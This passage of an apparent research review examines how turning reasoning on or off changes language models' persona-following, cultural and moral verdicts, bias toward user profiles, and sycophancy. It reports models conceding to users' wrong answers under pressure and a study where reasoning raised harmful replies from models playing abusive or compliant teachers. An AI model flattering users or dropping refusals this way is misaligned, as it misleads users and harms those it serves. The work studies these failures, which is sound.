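Rewarding only the majority label made Qwen3 slightly more accurate and slightly worse at estimating disagreement, as we would expect from Ni and colleagues' explanation. But in Llama, the same reward reduced the average gap. Training on examples with human splits produced much of the full method's improvement before any change to the reward. Lu and colleagues didn't train a version on the splits without rationales, so it is unclear how much the written reasoning contributed.

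The benefit of training only partly carries over to new tasks. When Qwen3 was trained on sarcasm instead of tweets, its average gap on the tweets fell from 0.269 to 0.228, but its correlation with the human shares also fell, from 0.58 to 0.53. The model became less overconfident but no better at predicting which tweets people would find offensive.

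## Cultural and moral judgment

In Pihulski and Kocoń's study, R1 labeled only about 8 to 9% of tweets differently across the American, Polish and Russian versions of the same political persona. For the centrist, the label varied on 22 of the 257 tweets that R1 answered clearly in every version.

In their abstract, Pihulski and Kocoń describe large reasoning models as more "sensitive to ideological and cultural variation". The gap between the far-right and progressive labels supports the ideological part. The cultural part conflicts with their own analysis, where they call the influence of nationality minimal and treat that consistency as a strength.

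The real effect of nationality may be somewhat larger, because the researchers dropped tweets on which R1's answers were closely split. For the progressive persona, 98 of the 297 tweets lacked a clear label in at least one version. A small effect of nationality would be most likely to change the answer on those tweets.

Even a large difference would have been hard to attribute to culture because nationality and prompt language always changed together. Any difference could come from the stated nationality, the language or the translation, and these effects could also cancel out. For example, if R1 judged insults more strictly under a Russian persona but the Russian translation made an insult sound milder, the label might not change. Separating the effects would require testing all nine combinations of nationality and language, including a Polish persona judging the English tweet.

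The study has no data on how Polish and Russian readers would react to these tweets, so it can't show whether R1's consistency is a merit. Someone who values civility may dislike the word "disgusting" in any country, in which case the label should stay the same. But if Russians care less than Americans about who insults the Democrats, R1 may have treated all three versions of the persona as American.

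### The language of the reasoning

R1 reasoned in English for 86% of the prompts, in Russian for 14% and never in Polish. A third of the prompts were in Russian, so it apparently reasoned in Russian for only about two-fifths of those. All 253 o4-mini summaries were in English, and Qwen3-8B used mostly English. The models therefore reasoned almost entirely in English about what a Polish reader would think.

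R1's Polish and Russian labels each have an average correlation of 0.83 with its English labels across the four political types. If English reasoning made verdicts more American, the Polish labels should have been closer to the English ones than the Russian labels were. This is only a rough check, because R1 chose the reasoning language itself and much of its reasoning about Russian prompts was also in English.

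Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, ran the controlled version of this test with moral dilemmas. They gave nine reasoning models each dilemma in English and in Chinese, and told the models to reason in one language or the other, which makes four combinations. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of dilemmas in which a model blames the narrator:

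| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 48% | 40% |
| Chinese dilemma | 44% | 38% |

Changing the reasoning language moves the share by 8 points in the first row and 6 in the second, an average of 7. Changing the dilemma's language moves it by 4 and 2 points, an average of 3. The real averages were close, at 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the dilemma's. In one case, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. The verdict was against the parents when the reasoning was in English and for them when it was in Chinese, whichever language the dilemma was in.

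This is good evidence that the language of the written reasoning affects moral verdicts, perhaps more than the language of the question does. However, the instruction could include an identity, such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so it worked partly as a persona. Li and colleagues tried to rule out this persona effect with a separate control experiment. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not produce Chinese reasoning even when told to.

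The shift did not bring the models closer to people. Half of the dilemmas came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Its users blamed the narrator in 53.6% of these dilemmas, while the models did so in 39.6% on average. The other half came from a Chinese collection, where the human figure was 50% and the model average was 29.7%. Most models became more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese, which took them further from the human figure even on the Chinese dilemmas. Neither human figure comes from a representative sample.

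*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, which reasoned step by step in six languages. One of the datasets has separate human labels for each language, so a model that adopted the values of each language's speakers should do about equally well in all of them. The average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' weaker command of Hindi and Arabic probably explains much of the gap, and annotators in some languages may have agreed with one another less.

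Farid and colleagues also examined the kind of moral argument used by the best model, Qwen3.5-27B. It argued most often from consequences in five of the six languages, and from duty in Hindi. Changing the language therefore changed the verdicts more than the style of moral argument. This finding covers only one model, and another model classified its reasoning, with an expert checking 40 examples.

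R1 sometimes brings in a culture suggested only by the prompt's language. In one test dilemma, a fictional country called Auroria had to decide whether to share clean-energy technology with a hostile neighbour. Asked in Chinese, R1 answered yes and appealed to China's own policy of international cooperation, although China did not appear in the question. It also tended to give more weight to social norms and collective harm in Chinese, and more to individual needs in English. But on open questions about cultural values, R1 usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning in English and often none in Chinese. Some of the difference between its English and Chinese answers may therefore come from the missing reasoning.

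Forcing a model to reason in another language can also make it worse at the task. In *MET* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score on a multilingual moral test fell by an average of 2.17 points when the researchers made it reason in the language of the question. After training, the same model reasoned in that language about 90% of the time and scored 1.23 points higher than the original. But training on a badly chosen dataset can make a model worse. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a model learned to control its reasoning language from mathematics, code and logic problems. It got worse at moral and cultural questions from both Japan and the English-speaking world, so the training had probably damaged its social judgment in general.

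### Cultural questions with thinking on and off

*x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two sets of cultural questions for the same models with thinking on and off. FORK covers food customs in ten regions, and CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about 45 regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs, first with thinking off and then with it on.

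| Model | FORK | CulturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6 → 73.7 | 68.8 → 70.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.5 → 73.9 | 75.5 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.3 → 81.9 | 78.8 → 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8 → 78.8 | 84.6 → 89.2 |

Thinking raised every model's score on CulturalBench by 2 to 5 points. On the food questions, it helped the two larger models and slightly hurt the two smaller ones. These effects are modest compared with those on competition mathematics, where thinking raised Qwen3-4B's score from 12.9% to 21.8%, probably because reasoning can help a model retrieve what it knows about how people in a region eat soup, for example, but can't supply knowledge it lacks. The questions also have right answers and involve no persona, so the results reflect knowledge of a culture more than the ability to judge as a member of it.

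Ye and colleagues mainly studied which language a model should reason in. They had each model answer 4,413 cultural questions twice, reasoning once in English and once in another language, and trained it on whichever answer was better. The trained models then chose a reasoning language for each question. Scores on FORK rose by 4.4 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.9 for Qwen3-14B and 0.7 for Qwen3-32B. Training only on the better answers could explain part of the gain, but the result still suggests that R1 and Qwen3-8B may have drawn on less knowledge of Poland and Russia because they reasoned in English.

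Thinking has less effect when the prompt leaves the relevant viewpoint unstated. *JaleesBench* (2026) tests whether AI assistants make good spiritual company. In a condition that left the faith unstated, turning on thinking changed three models' scores by amounts within the margin of error. Gemma 4 31B went from −0.34 to −0.30, GLM-5.1 from −0.18 to −0.17 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.23 to 0.20. The researchers conclude that the models failed to recognise the religious side of the situation, and that reasoning for longer about the wrong question didn't help. R1 had a comparable weakness when Ni and colleagues asked it to estimate disagreement in an unnamed crowd.

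### Inferring a country's norms and applying them

One remedy is to give the model an explicit description of the culture to reason from. In *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025) had models write these descriptions using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. For each of 18 countries and 13 topics, the model was given five survey questions with the country's most common answer to each. It turned each question and answer into a short norm (for example, that most Americans believe in life after death), then summarised the five in a broader statement. The researchers put these norms into a prompt that told the model it was a real person with, say, an American cultural background, and asked it the remaining survey questions.

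They scored the answers by their distance from the most common human answers:

score = 100 × (1 − √[(*a₁* − *r₁*)² + … + (*a_N* − *r_N*)²] / *D*).

Here *aᵢ* is the number assigned to the country's most common answer to question *i*, *rᵢ* is the number assigned to the model's answer, and *D* is the largest possible distance. A score of 100 means the model gave the majority answer every time.

The gains grew with model size. When each reasoning model wrote its own norms, the score rose by 0.44 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.67 for the 8-billion and 2.69 for the 14-billion. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger reasoning ability, but their comparison with ordinary models suggests a different explanation. All four models below used norms that the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had written.

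| Model | Reasoning | Without norms | With norms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's outputs | Yes | 64.13 | 65.60 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 62.96 | 64.10 | 1.14 |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's outputs | Yes | 65.55 | 68.24 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 66.56 | 68.86 | 2.30 |

Reasoning added 0.3 to 0.4 points to the gain, while switching from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen added about 1.2, whether or not the model reasoned. A model that doesn't reason scored highest. The 1,024-token limit may have cut off some of the reasoning models' longer traces, so the comparison could be slightly unfair to them. But the results give little support to the claim that reasoning models make better use of cultural norms.

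Reasoning may have contributed at an earlier stage, when the 14-billion-parameter model turned survey answers into norms. Giving that model the raw answers instead of the norms raised its score to 67.21, so more than half of its gain came from seeing how people had answered. The raw answers lowered the scores of the two smaller models. An explanation prepared in advance seems easier to use than the facts behind it. Joshi and colleagues found something similar when they added invented reasons to people's survey answers.

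Wang and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model on reasoning that mentioned the norms, which raised its score by only 1.35 points. One example shows what changed. Both versions were asked, as an American, whether they would object to drug addicts as neighbours, and most Americans in the survey said they would. The original model reasoned at length about compassion, drawing on its own values rather than the persona's, and answered that it wouldn't object. The trained model first considered American attitudes to health and safety, and gave the majority answer.

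Like accuracy in the German survey, the score can be high even if a model gives every simulated American the same answers, or gives answers that are common everywhere. Scoring its American answers against those from another country, such as China, would have revealed the second problem.

### Choosing a custom, producing it and following a false one

The method also depends on the norms being true. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the norms are false. They built 9,261 scenarios from documented customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which by local custom the host should open later. The model either chose between opening the gift and putting it aside, or gave advice in its own words, which two other models compared with the documented custom. In each pair of numbers below,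 the first is the percentage of correct choices and the second is the percentage of free answers that fitted the custom.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| Country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| Relevant value | 81.6 / 64.3 | 94.1 / 60.8 | 93.4 / 75.1 |
| Country and true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
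| Country and false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

Arif and colleagues conclude that models choose the documented behaviour far more often than they produce it in free answers, so multiple-choice tests overstate their cultural competence. The warning is sensible, but guessing may explain much of the gap. A model that knows the custom in half the scenarios and guesses in the rest would choose correctly 75% of the time. After correcting for guessing, the rates of correct choices with only the country named are 51%, 67% and 75%, close to the 58%, 63% and 75% of free answers that matched the documented behaviour.

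When the prompt states a value, such as the importance of not offending others, two of the models are still better at choosing a fitting answer than at producing one. After the same correction, Gemma chose well in 88% of cases and produced a fitting answer in 61%, compared with 87% and 75% for Qwen. A model can often use a value to pick the better of two options without being able to come up with that option itself. This matters for personas because a profile like Linda Carter's consists largely of values, and giving a tweet a yes-or-no label tests only the easier task of choosing.

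The false norms had a much larger effect. When the prompt stated a false norm, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the models usually chose the answer that matched it, and their accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The models still contained the correct information about the real custom. In cases where Llama gave the right free-form answer from the country alone, it gave that answer only 25.5% of the time once the false norm was added. This rose to 88.9% when the researchers blocked the norm's text from influencing the answer inside the model.

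How often the models resisted a false norm depended on how the prompt presented it. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 7.5% of answers fitted the real custom. When the user expressed doubt about the same norm, 43% to 91% did. Fine-tuning on examples of false norms raised resistance to between 85% and 93%, but the models then followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

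The study didn't compare answers with and without reasoning. A model that reasons could check a stated norm against what it knows, but it could also write a false norm into its trace and build on it. Llama restated the false norm as a fact in 75% of its answers. Users sometimes want a model to accept a stated norm that differs from the usual custom. If a persona is an Indonesian who opens presents at once, a faithful answer follows the description of the person rather than the custom of the country. Arif and colleagues warn that their training can make a model dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

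A persona can also change how accurately a model judges the customs of a country unrelated to that persona. In *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave four models 36 personas, one at a time, and asked whether an action was acceptable in a given country. The models answered without explanation. On stories from 75 countries, Gemma 2 27B was right 58.1% of the time as a woman and 53.8% as a man. GPT-4o mini was right 57.0% of the time as a doctor and 50.7% as a physically disabled person.

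The title's contrast between women and men holds in only five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and with GPT-4o mini the man persona did slightly better on both datasets. The largest differences come from Mistral 7B, which scored 12.5% on yes-or-no questions without a persona. Guessing would get about half of those right, so Mistral probably often failed to answer in the required format, and some personas may only have helped it with that. All four models answered without explicit reasoning, so the study did not test whether reasoning would have helped them treat the question as one about the country.

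### Scores for moral reasoning

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, tested whether reasoning makes a model's moral judgment more advanced. They told 14 models to play a teacher and gave them 88 dilemmas from school life, such as a conflict between a pupil's confidence and the school's rules. Nine experts assigned each answer to one of three levels from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. At level 1 people act to avoid punishment or to benefit themselves, at level 2 they follow rules and social expectations, and at level 3 they appeal to universal principles. A model's score is essentially the average level of its answers.

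Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-235B raised this score from 2.68 to 2.81. If no answers were at level 1, about 71 of the 88 answers appealed to principles with reasoning on, compared with about 60 with it off. Jiang and colleagues call the link causal because the model was otherwise the same. But the model's non-reasoning scores in English and Chinese match to two decimal places in all five types of dilemma, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If one row was copied from the other, the 2.68 may belong to the wrong language.

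Other pairs of models don't show the effect. R1 scored 1.97 in English and DeepSeek-V3 2.00. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.00 and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B 2.74. Jiang and colleagues report a significant advantage for reasoning models as a group (p = 0.018), but a standard rank test on the 14 overall scores gives a p-value of about 0.3. They may have tested individual answers instead, and answers from the same model aren't independent.

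The language of the dilemmas made a far bigger difference. In Chinese, R1's score rose to 2.92, V3's to 2.93 and QwQ-32B's to 2.88. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from Chinese companies absorbed ethical norms from Chinese training text. That doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B barely changed while the smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models gained almost a full level.

R1 showed the opposite pattern on the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire for people that is based on the same theory. It presents a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and asks how important each of 12 considerations is. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher for those who favour universal principles. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, which places it between self-interest and social convention. GPT-4, which doesn't write out reasoning unless asked, had scored about 56 in English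 and 49 in Chinese in earlier research. R1 therefore seems more principled in Chinese by one measure and less principled by the other, so it is doubtful that either captures a stable property of the model.

Both scores measure the kind of reason a model gives or prefers, not whether its verdict is right, whether anyone would agree with it, or how finely the model weighs the details of a case. The experts might also rate a reasoning model at a higher level just because it writes a fuller justification. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) examines verdicts instead and finds that thinking hardly changes how much five models agree overall.

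A higher level can mean a less faithful persona, because many real teachers would settle some of these dilemmas by pointing to the school's rules, which counts as level 2. Jiang and colleagues did not give the dilemmas to human teachers, but they did give 100 teachers a personality questionnaire. The models scored as more idealised and less emotional than the teachers, and turning on Qwen3-235B's reasoning barely changed its personality scores.

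Reasoning had a clearer effect when models played bad teachers. Jiang and colleagues had models reply to students as a teacher who was incompetent, insulting, lazy or willing to go along with inappropriate requests. Experts judged 68 of Qwen3-235B's 100 replies harmful without reasoning, and 89 of 100 with it. Most of the increase came from the teacher who went along with inappropriate requests, whose harmful replies rose from 0 to 14 out of 25. This is one of the few comparisons in which the same model plays an assigned role with reasoning on and off. The result fits the idea that reasoning makes a model follow its role more closely, but reasoning may also have weakened the model's refusals whatever the role. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't have the model answer the same students as an ordinary teacher.

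## When the stated viewpoint should not change the answer

Following an assigned persona closely is useful only if the model can also ignore identities that are irrelevant to the question. Its answer should change only when the detail that changed is a good reason for a different answer, and an experimenter has to decide whether it is before interpreting the change. When small models marked mathematics answers, every change with the persona was unwanted, because the student's answer was either right or wrong.

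Other cases are less clear. The people in a moral dilemma can differ in ways that matter, such as how badly they need something, or in ways that don't, such as nationality. If an assistant remembers that its user is a single mother with two jobs, that should affect its advice about her evenings but not its answer to a question about a stranger. A user's stated opinion can be weak evidence about a fact, and advice on a personal decision should depend partly on it.

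### Identities in moral dilemmas

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios. Each model judged every scenario three times with thinking off and three times with it on, and the majority verdict in each mode counted. For Gemini, "off" meant its minimal thinking setting. Thirty of the scenarios formed ten triplets. The three scenarios in each triplet described the same situation but involved people who differed in traits such as race, religion, age or occupation.

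The inconsistency coefficient is the share of triplets in which the three verdicts are not all the same. If a model permits an act by a citizen but forbids the same act by an immigrant, that triplet counts as inconsistent.

| Model | Coefficient, thinking off | Coefficient, thinking on | Verdicts changed by thinking | Frameworks changed by thinking | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
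| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% | 10% | 532 |

With ten triplets, 0.10 corresponds to one triplet. Thinking made two triplets consistent in DeepSeek and one each in GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. If thinking were as likely to create an inconsistency as to remove one, all four changes would be removals one time in 16. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the models judged the same scenarios and their results therefore aren't independent.

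The coefficient also counts differences that a careful judge would make. In one triplet, the thief is an unemployed parent whose children haven't eaten for two days, a working-class parent whose pay is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. Without explicit reasoning, DeepSeek permitted the first two thefts and not the third. These people differ in need as well as class, so most readers would probably agree with DeepSeek.

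This triplet accounts for the full 0.10 that remained in each model with thinking on. Its three scenarios are not among the 21 on which the models disagreed with thinking off, so all five models must have given DeepSeek's verdicts. They are also not among the four on which a single model departed from a unanimous verdict once thinking was on. Claude changed only one verdict in the whole benchmark, and that change could not have made this triplet consistent and another inconsistent. All five models therefore still distinguished between the thieves with thinking on.

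Thinking removed every inconsistency except the one that was probably justified, and a perfect score of 0 would have been worse. This result is more encouraging than the coefficient alone suggests, but it rests on only four changes. The triplets that changed are among three, about killing an abuser, an allocation that depends on age, and harm done by a professional. Age can be a legitimate reason in an allocation, so not every change is necessarily an improvement. The coefficient also doesn't show which person received the harsher verdict.

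Madur also had the models name the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian (judging by consequences) or deontological (judging by duties). In every model, thinking changed the named framework more often than the verdict. Some of this is noise, since across three runs of the same setting the framework varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on at most 7.

On the 21 disputed scenarios, the share of model pairs that agreed rose from 54% without thinking to 67% with it. Part of that rise could also be chance. These scenarios were classed as disputed because the models disagreed on them when thinking was off, so random changes in the verdicts would tend to increase agreement.

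The five models reasoned at very different lengths. Claude averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 wrote 80 times as much. Claude's stability is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning did not always come with more changed verdicts, though. Gemini wrote about six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts, perhaps because its two settings were so similar.

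### User profiles in memory

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a profile of the user in memory and asked them about other people's feelings. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he most likely feels joy, whoever the user is. The researchers dropped 9 of the 42 questions because annotators judged that people from different backgrounds might reasonably answer them differently.

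Each of 30 profiles had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. In one pair, the advantaged user is a white male historian who holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and owns a Georgian townhouse. The disadvantaged user is a Black woman who teaches history part-time at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay library fees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

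| Model | Reasoning | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.7 | 69.0 | 68.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Yes | 66.7 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | No | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | No | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |

R1's accuracy fell about eight points when the user was disadvantaged, and V3's fell one and a half. R1 also responded strongly to political personas, while V3 barely did, so R1 may be responding even to personas that should not affect its answers. R1 was still more accurate than V3 in every condition. The test had only 33 questions, so R1's drop amounts to fewer than three questions on average.

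Reasoning doesn't explain the pattern across all the models. Llama 3.2 90B, which doesn't reason, lost the most, and the profiles hardly affected either Phi model. In a second experiment, with 81 shorter profiles that varied in gender, age, religion and ethnicity, Fang and colleagues report that thinking versions of models were less biased than the standard ones. That comparison is closer to a test of reasoning than the one between R1 and V3, and it had the opposite result.

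R1's reasoning drew on the profile in 71% of its wrong answers for disadvantaged users and 93% for advantaged ones. But the researchers classified only the wrong answers, and the profile may have appeared just as often in the right ones. R1 was also more accurate with the advantaged profiles, even though a larger share of its errors drew on them, so using the profile can't be the whole cause. In GPT-OSS 20B, fewer than 4% of the errors involved the profile, and the model was more accurate with a profile than without one.

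The researchers also tested advice by rewriting questions about a stranger's problem as requests from the user. Sensitivity is harder to call a fault here, because a person with two jobs may need different advice about stress than a wealthy executive does. The annotators checked these questions before the rewrite, so they may have kept some in which the user's own circumstances should matter.

### Opinions stated by the user

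Reasoning seems best at preventing sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, when the model can use it to check what the user says.

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user ask a question and then insist three times on a particular answer. They tested eight models with reasoning off, then retested two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at maximum reasoning. On hard logic puzzles where the user's answer was wrong, Claude ended up adopting it in 19.2% of conversations without reasoning and Luna in 12.5%. With reasoning, both rates were zero. Claude's improvement is partly an artefact, because some of its longest attempts ran out of tokens and were not counted. Among conversations that finished in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points.

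Most of these concessions came from models that couldn't solve the puzzle. Without reasoning, the models conceded in 35.5% of conversations about hard puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of those about puzzles they could. Reasoning raised the share of hard puzzles that Luna solved from 24% to 98%, so it more often had a correct answer to keep. Reasoning may not have changed how much weight Luna gave to the user's opinion.

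The same study included personal choices, which have no right answer. Reasoning reduced how often Claude endorsed the user's choice from 44.2% to 25.2%, while Luna endorsed it about 90% of the time with or without reasoning. It isn't obvious which model behaved better, since what the user wants is relevant to such a choice.

Reasoning does little to help a model check a user's claim when the model only partly recalls the relevant fact. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" from memory, either with no opinion from the user or after the user had suggested an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much accuracy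 depends on whether the user suggests the right or wrong answer.

| Model | Reasoning | No opinion | User suggests wrong answer | User suggests right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | Off | 53.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-Plus | On | 61.3 | 56.1 | 71.0 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Off | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | On | 56.7 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 9.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Off | 44.3 | 42.1 | 52.7 | 10.6 |
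| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | On | 62.8 | 63.0 | 73.1 | 10.1 |

Reasoning made Qwen and DeepSeek much more sensitive to the user's opinion and left Doubao's sensitivity about the same. It also made all three models more accurate in every column, so a user who is wrong still gets more accurate answers with reasoning on.

The models were especially likely to follow the user when they had been uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen changed 56% of its "uncertain" answers to the user's wrong answer, and Doubao changed 40%. All three models had lower rates with reasoning off. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models were uncertain about fewer questions to begin with when reasoning was on, and those were probably the hardest. Telling the models not to accommodate the user helped Qwen, but it made DeepSeek and Doubao answer "uncertain" more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not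 a consistent safeguard, and their figures support this.

The source of the suggested answer also matters on questions of opinion. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting in six older models. The prompt suggested an answer the model had not chosen on its own and attributed it either to the user or to "a Stanford professor". About half of the questions had right answers. The rest were moral dilemmas, assessments of arguments and survey questions. The table shows the published counts summed across all six models.

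| Type of question | Who suggests the answer | Model agrees only without reasoning | Model agrees only with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a right answer | User | 923 | 444 |
| Has a right answer | Professor | 1,610 | 347 |
| Has no right answer | User | 1,705 | 1,834 |
| Has no right answer | Professor | 4,229 | 551 |

Feng and colleagues write that reasoning generally reduces sycophancy. The totals support this in three of the four rows, but when users gave their own view on a subjective question, reasoning created slightly more agreement than it removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for much of that increase, with 615 new cases of agreement and only 7 removed. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, with 86 new cases and 624 removed.

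Some of the apparent resistance to the suggestion is a switch to a third answer, which matches neither the suggestion nor the model's original choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning raised the share of these answers from about 4% to over 30%. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it probably reasoned even when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

Reasoning models also keep their position longer in a debate. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) gave models a position to defend while the user repeatedly disagreed. R1 kept its position for an average of 4.85 of five turns, compared with 4.16 for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 4.97, compared with 4.67 for GPT-4o. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the user in these debates never offers a reason, so the test can't distinguish sensible firmness from unwillingness to change position.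 Because the prompt assigned the position, the test also can't separate resistance to the user from obedience to the prompt. R1's persistence may be another case of following an assigned viewpoint closely.

Adding more reasoning to a model that already reasons has no clear effect on sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured how much models' advice favored arguments for what the user was already inclined to do. Between the lowest and highest effort settings of three models, the share of supporting arguments changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, the length of the reasoning did not reliably predict whether the answer was sycophantic.

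### Could one mechanism explain both effects?

Reasoning might help a model work out what a question depends on, which would make it follow an assigned persona more and irrelevant identities less. For example, a far-right reader's verdict depends on the reader's politics, while whether a theft is excusable depends on need but not nationality. The theft triplet fits this explanation, because the models still distinguished cases by need while other differences disappeared. R1's errors with user profiles and the growing influence of the user's opinion on Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 do not fit it.

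Those results suggest instead that reasoning amplifies whatever it mentions, relevant or not. Once a trace includes a statement that the user is poor, or that the user believes the answer is yes, the final answer depends on that statement too. Research on models' internal activations shows that agreement with the user can develop during reasoning. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used simple classifiers to detect this agreement in four models. Their accuracy was 55 to 68% at the end of the prompt (guessing would give 50%) and 73 to 78% by a key sentence in the reasoning. Feng and colleagues saw agreement build up during the reasoning of three small models, but they had sorted the traces by final answer, so each group had to end up leaning toward its own answer. Neither study decides between the two explanations, because a model that was sorting relevant details from irrelevant ones would also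 do so during its reasoning.

A third possibility is that reasoning makes a model more likely to give the same answer each time it is asked. This would remove chance differences between irrelevant identities and could widen a small existing gap between two personas, even if the model never judged whether the persona was relevant. It can't be true in every case, since reasoning made some models' answers to repeated questionnaires less stable.

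The three explanations predict different results:

| What reasoning does | Effect of an assigned persona | Effect of an irrelevant identity | Variation between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates relevant details from irrelevant ones | Rises | Falls | No clear prediction |
| Amplifies whatever it mentions | Rises | Rises | No clear prediction |
| Settles on one answer | Rises if the persona already tilts the answer | Falls if the differences were mostly chance | Falls |

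An experimenter could test them using one model whose thinking can be turned off, placing the same description, such as "a far-right voter", in different parts of the prompt. The voter could be the persona or the user, as in Fu and colleagues' study, or a person in the case. The model would judge election tweets, where the persona should matter, and factual claims, where the user's politics should not. Running every prompt several times would show how many of the changes are due to chance.

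The experiment would also need identities that should affect the judgment, like the hungry family in the theft triplet. Without them, it couldn't distinguish a model that had learned to ignore irrelevant details about the people in a case from one that had become less sensitive to all details about them.

Editing the traces would then test whether the reasoning is responsible. If a trace contains a statement that the user's background is irrelevant, the experimenter could delete it, let the model finish, and see whether the background starts to affect the answer. For an assigned persona, the experimenter could delete the sentence in which the model infers what that person values. If the first deletion increases the effect of the user's background and the second reduces the effect of the persona, that would be good evidence that the model's reasoning determines which viewpoint affects its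 answer.
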